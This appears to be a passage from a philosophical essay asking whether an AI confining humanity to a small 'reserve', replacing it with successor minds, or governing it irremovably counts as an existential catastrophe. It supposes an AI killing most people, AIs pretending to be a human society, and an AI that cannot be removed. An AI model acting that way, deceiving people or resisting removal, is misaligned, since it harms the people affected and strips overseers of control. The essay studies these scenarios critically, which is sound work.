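Bostrom noticed this difficulty in 2002. If a desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity 80 years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He left open whether desirability should be defined that way.

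The earlier calculation comes out very differently for somebody alive today. A full future may contain far more people than the reserve, but it isn't a thousand times better for any one of them. Suppose it would be twice as good for this person as a long, happy life in the reserve. A 50 per cent chance of the full future, with death otherwise, is then worth exactly as much to them as a guaranteed place in the reserve, so someone who disliked gambling with their life would choose the reserve.

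But the reserve has room for only one in 800,000 of the people now alive. If the AI killed everyone else, almost nobody would benefit from the bargain. If instead each generation were half the size of the last, the population would fall to 10,000 in about 20 generations, and nobody would have to die early. These outcomes are very different for people alive today, but they are nearly the same under a definition of existential catastrophe based on the value of the whole future.

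Some philosophers go further and deny that lost potential is a harm, since people who never exist can't miss anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, argued in 2017 that extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who exist. Greaves uses the badness of extinction as the benchmark in her definition, but accepts that it is controversial. For anyone who doesn't think extinction is enormously bad, an event nearly as bad may not be a catastrophe either. They would need another standard, though many would still want a word for permanent tyranny.

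This objection is persuasive about empty galaxies but much less so about the reserve, whose future residents would exist and would live under limits somebody else had imposed. They might owe their existence to the reserve, as a zoo-born elephant owes its existence to the zoo, but they could still reasonably complain about being confined. That complaint would be about their own lives and wouldn't depend on how many people might have lived near other stars.

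### A worthy successor

The verdicts so far assume that the AI does nothing worthwhile with the universe. Some of them would change if it did. An AI that people built is "Earth-originating intelligent life". On a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, then, humanity could dwindle to 10,000 people without any great loss of potential, provided the AI's development was desirable.

Greaves thinks it would be a mistake to care about the human species as such. If other intelligent, feeling beings replaced humans, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She adds that even an AI without feelings could prevent the replacement from being a catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings who lived well. On this view, whether the reserve is a catastrophe depends almost entirely on what happens outside it, so the welfare of its residents makes little difference.

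It may be very hard to tell whether the successor is worthy. *Dystopia* describes Bostrom's example of a highly advanced society that contains no conscious beings. It might seem to thrive, and its members might insist that their lives were worth living, but on many theories nobody there would have a life that could go well or badly. Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering might not mind such a world, because nobody in it would suffer.

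Nesov's test is whether humanity would, after reflection, endorse the new minds as a good part of its own future. This is a better test than asking the successor, though it works only if people are still around to reflect and can still refuse. It also lets people reject a successor, even a happier one, because they want their languages, families and ways of life to continue. An impartial observer might think that unreasonable, but the people choosing aren't impartial, and few of them would accept happier replacements for their own children.

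### Consent and a way back

The more likely the diminishment is to be reversed, the weaker the case for calling it an existential catastrophe. Suppose a full future is worth 1,000 and permanent life in the reserve is worth 1, and that the chance of a full future was once 50 per cent and is now 1 per cent. The reserve's expected value is then about 11 rather than 1, still a loss of nearly 98 per cent from the original 500. If the chance is 10 per cent, the loss is about 80 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, no expected value has been lost, and the reserve is a refuge, as conservationists intend a captive herd to be.

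These calculations don't distinguish between a way out that people can use and one that only the AI can open, if both have, say, a 10 per cent chance of success. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who cares about control, because in the first case people can improve the odds.

The stored minds could not get out of storage by themselves. In a comment on his post, Nesov describes an AI that lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs at first pretending to be a human society so that the new people have someone to learn from. He says this would preserve the future of humanity but kill everyone now living. The AIs' teaching would resemble the honeyeaters' tutoring, except that no earlier humans would be left to check whether it was correct. If the AI never restarted humanity, keeping the records would be no better for anyone than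 extinction.

Consent makes only a limited difference to whether permanent diminishment is an existential catastrophe. Ord counts desired dystopias as catastrophes even though most people in them want the world they have. People can give up their own freedom, but they can't consent for descendants who will live under the same guardian for a million years. A unanimous vote would make the guardianship less of a wrong to the voters, but later generations' prospects would be just as limited.

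A vote that later generations could repeat would be different. If people let an AI govern for 50 years and could then take back control, they would keep most of their prospects, and perhaps improve them if the AI was wise. To be able to take back control, people would need to keep the knowledge and the means to govern themselves, and the AI would have to be unable to refuse. An AI that nobody could remove would not meet these conditions, even if everyone had voted for it.
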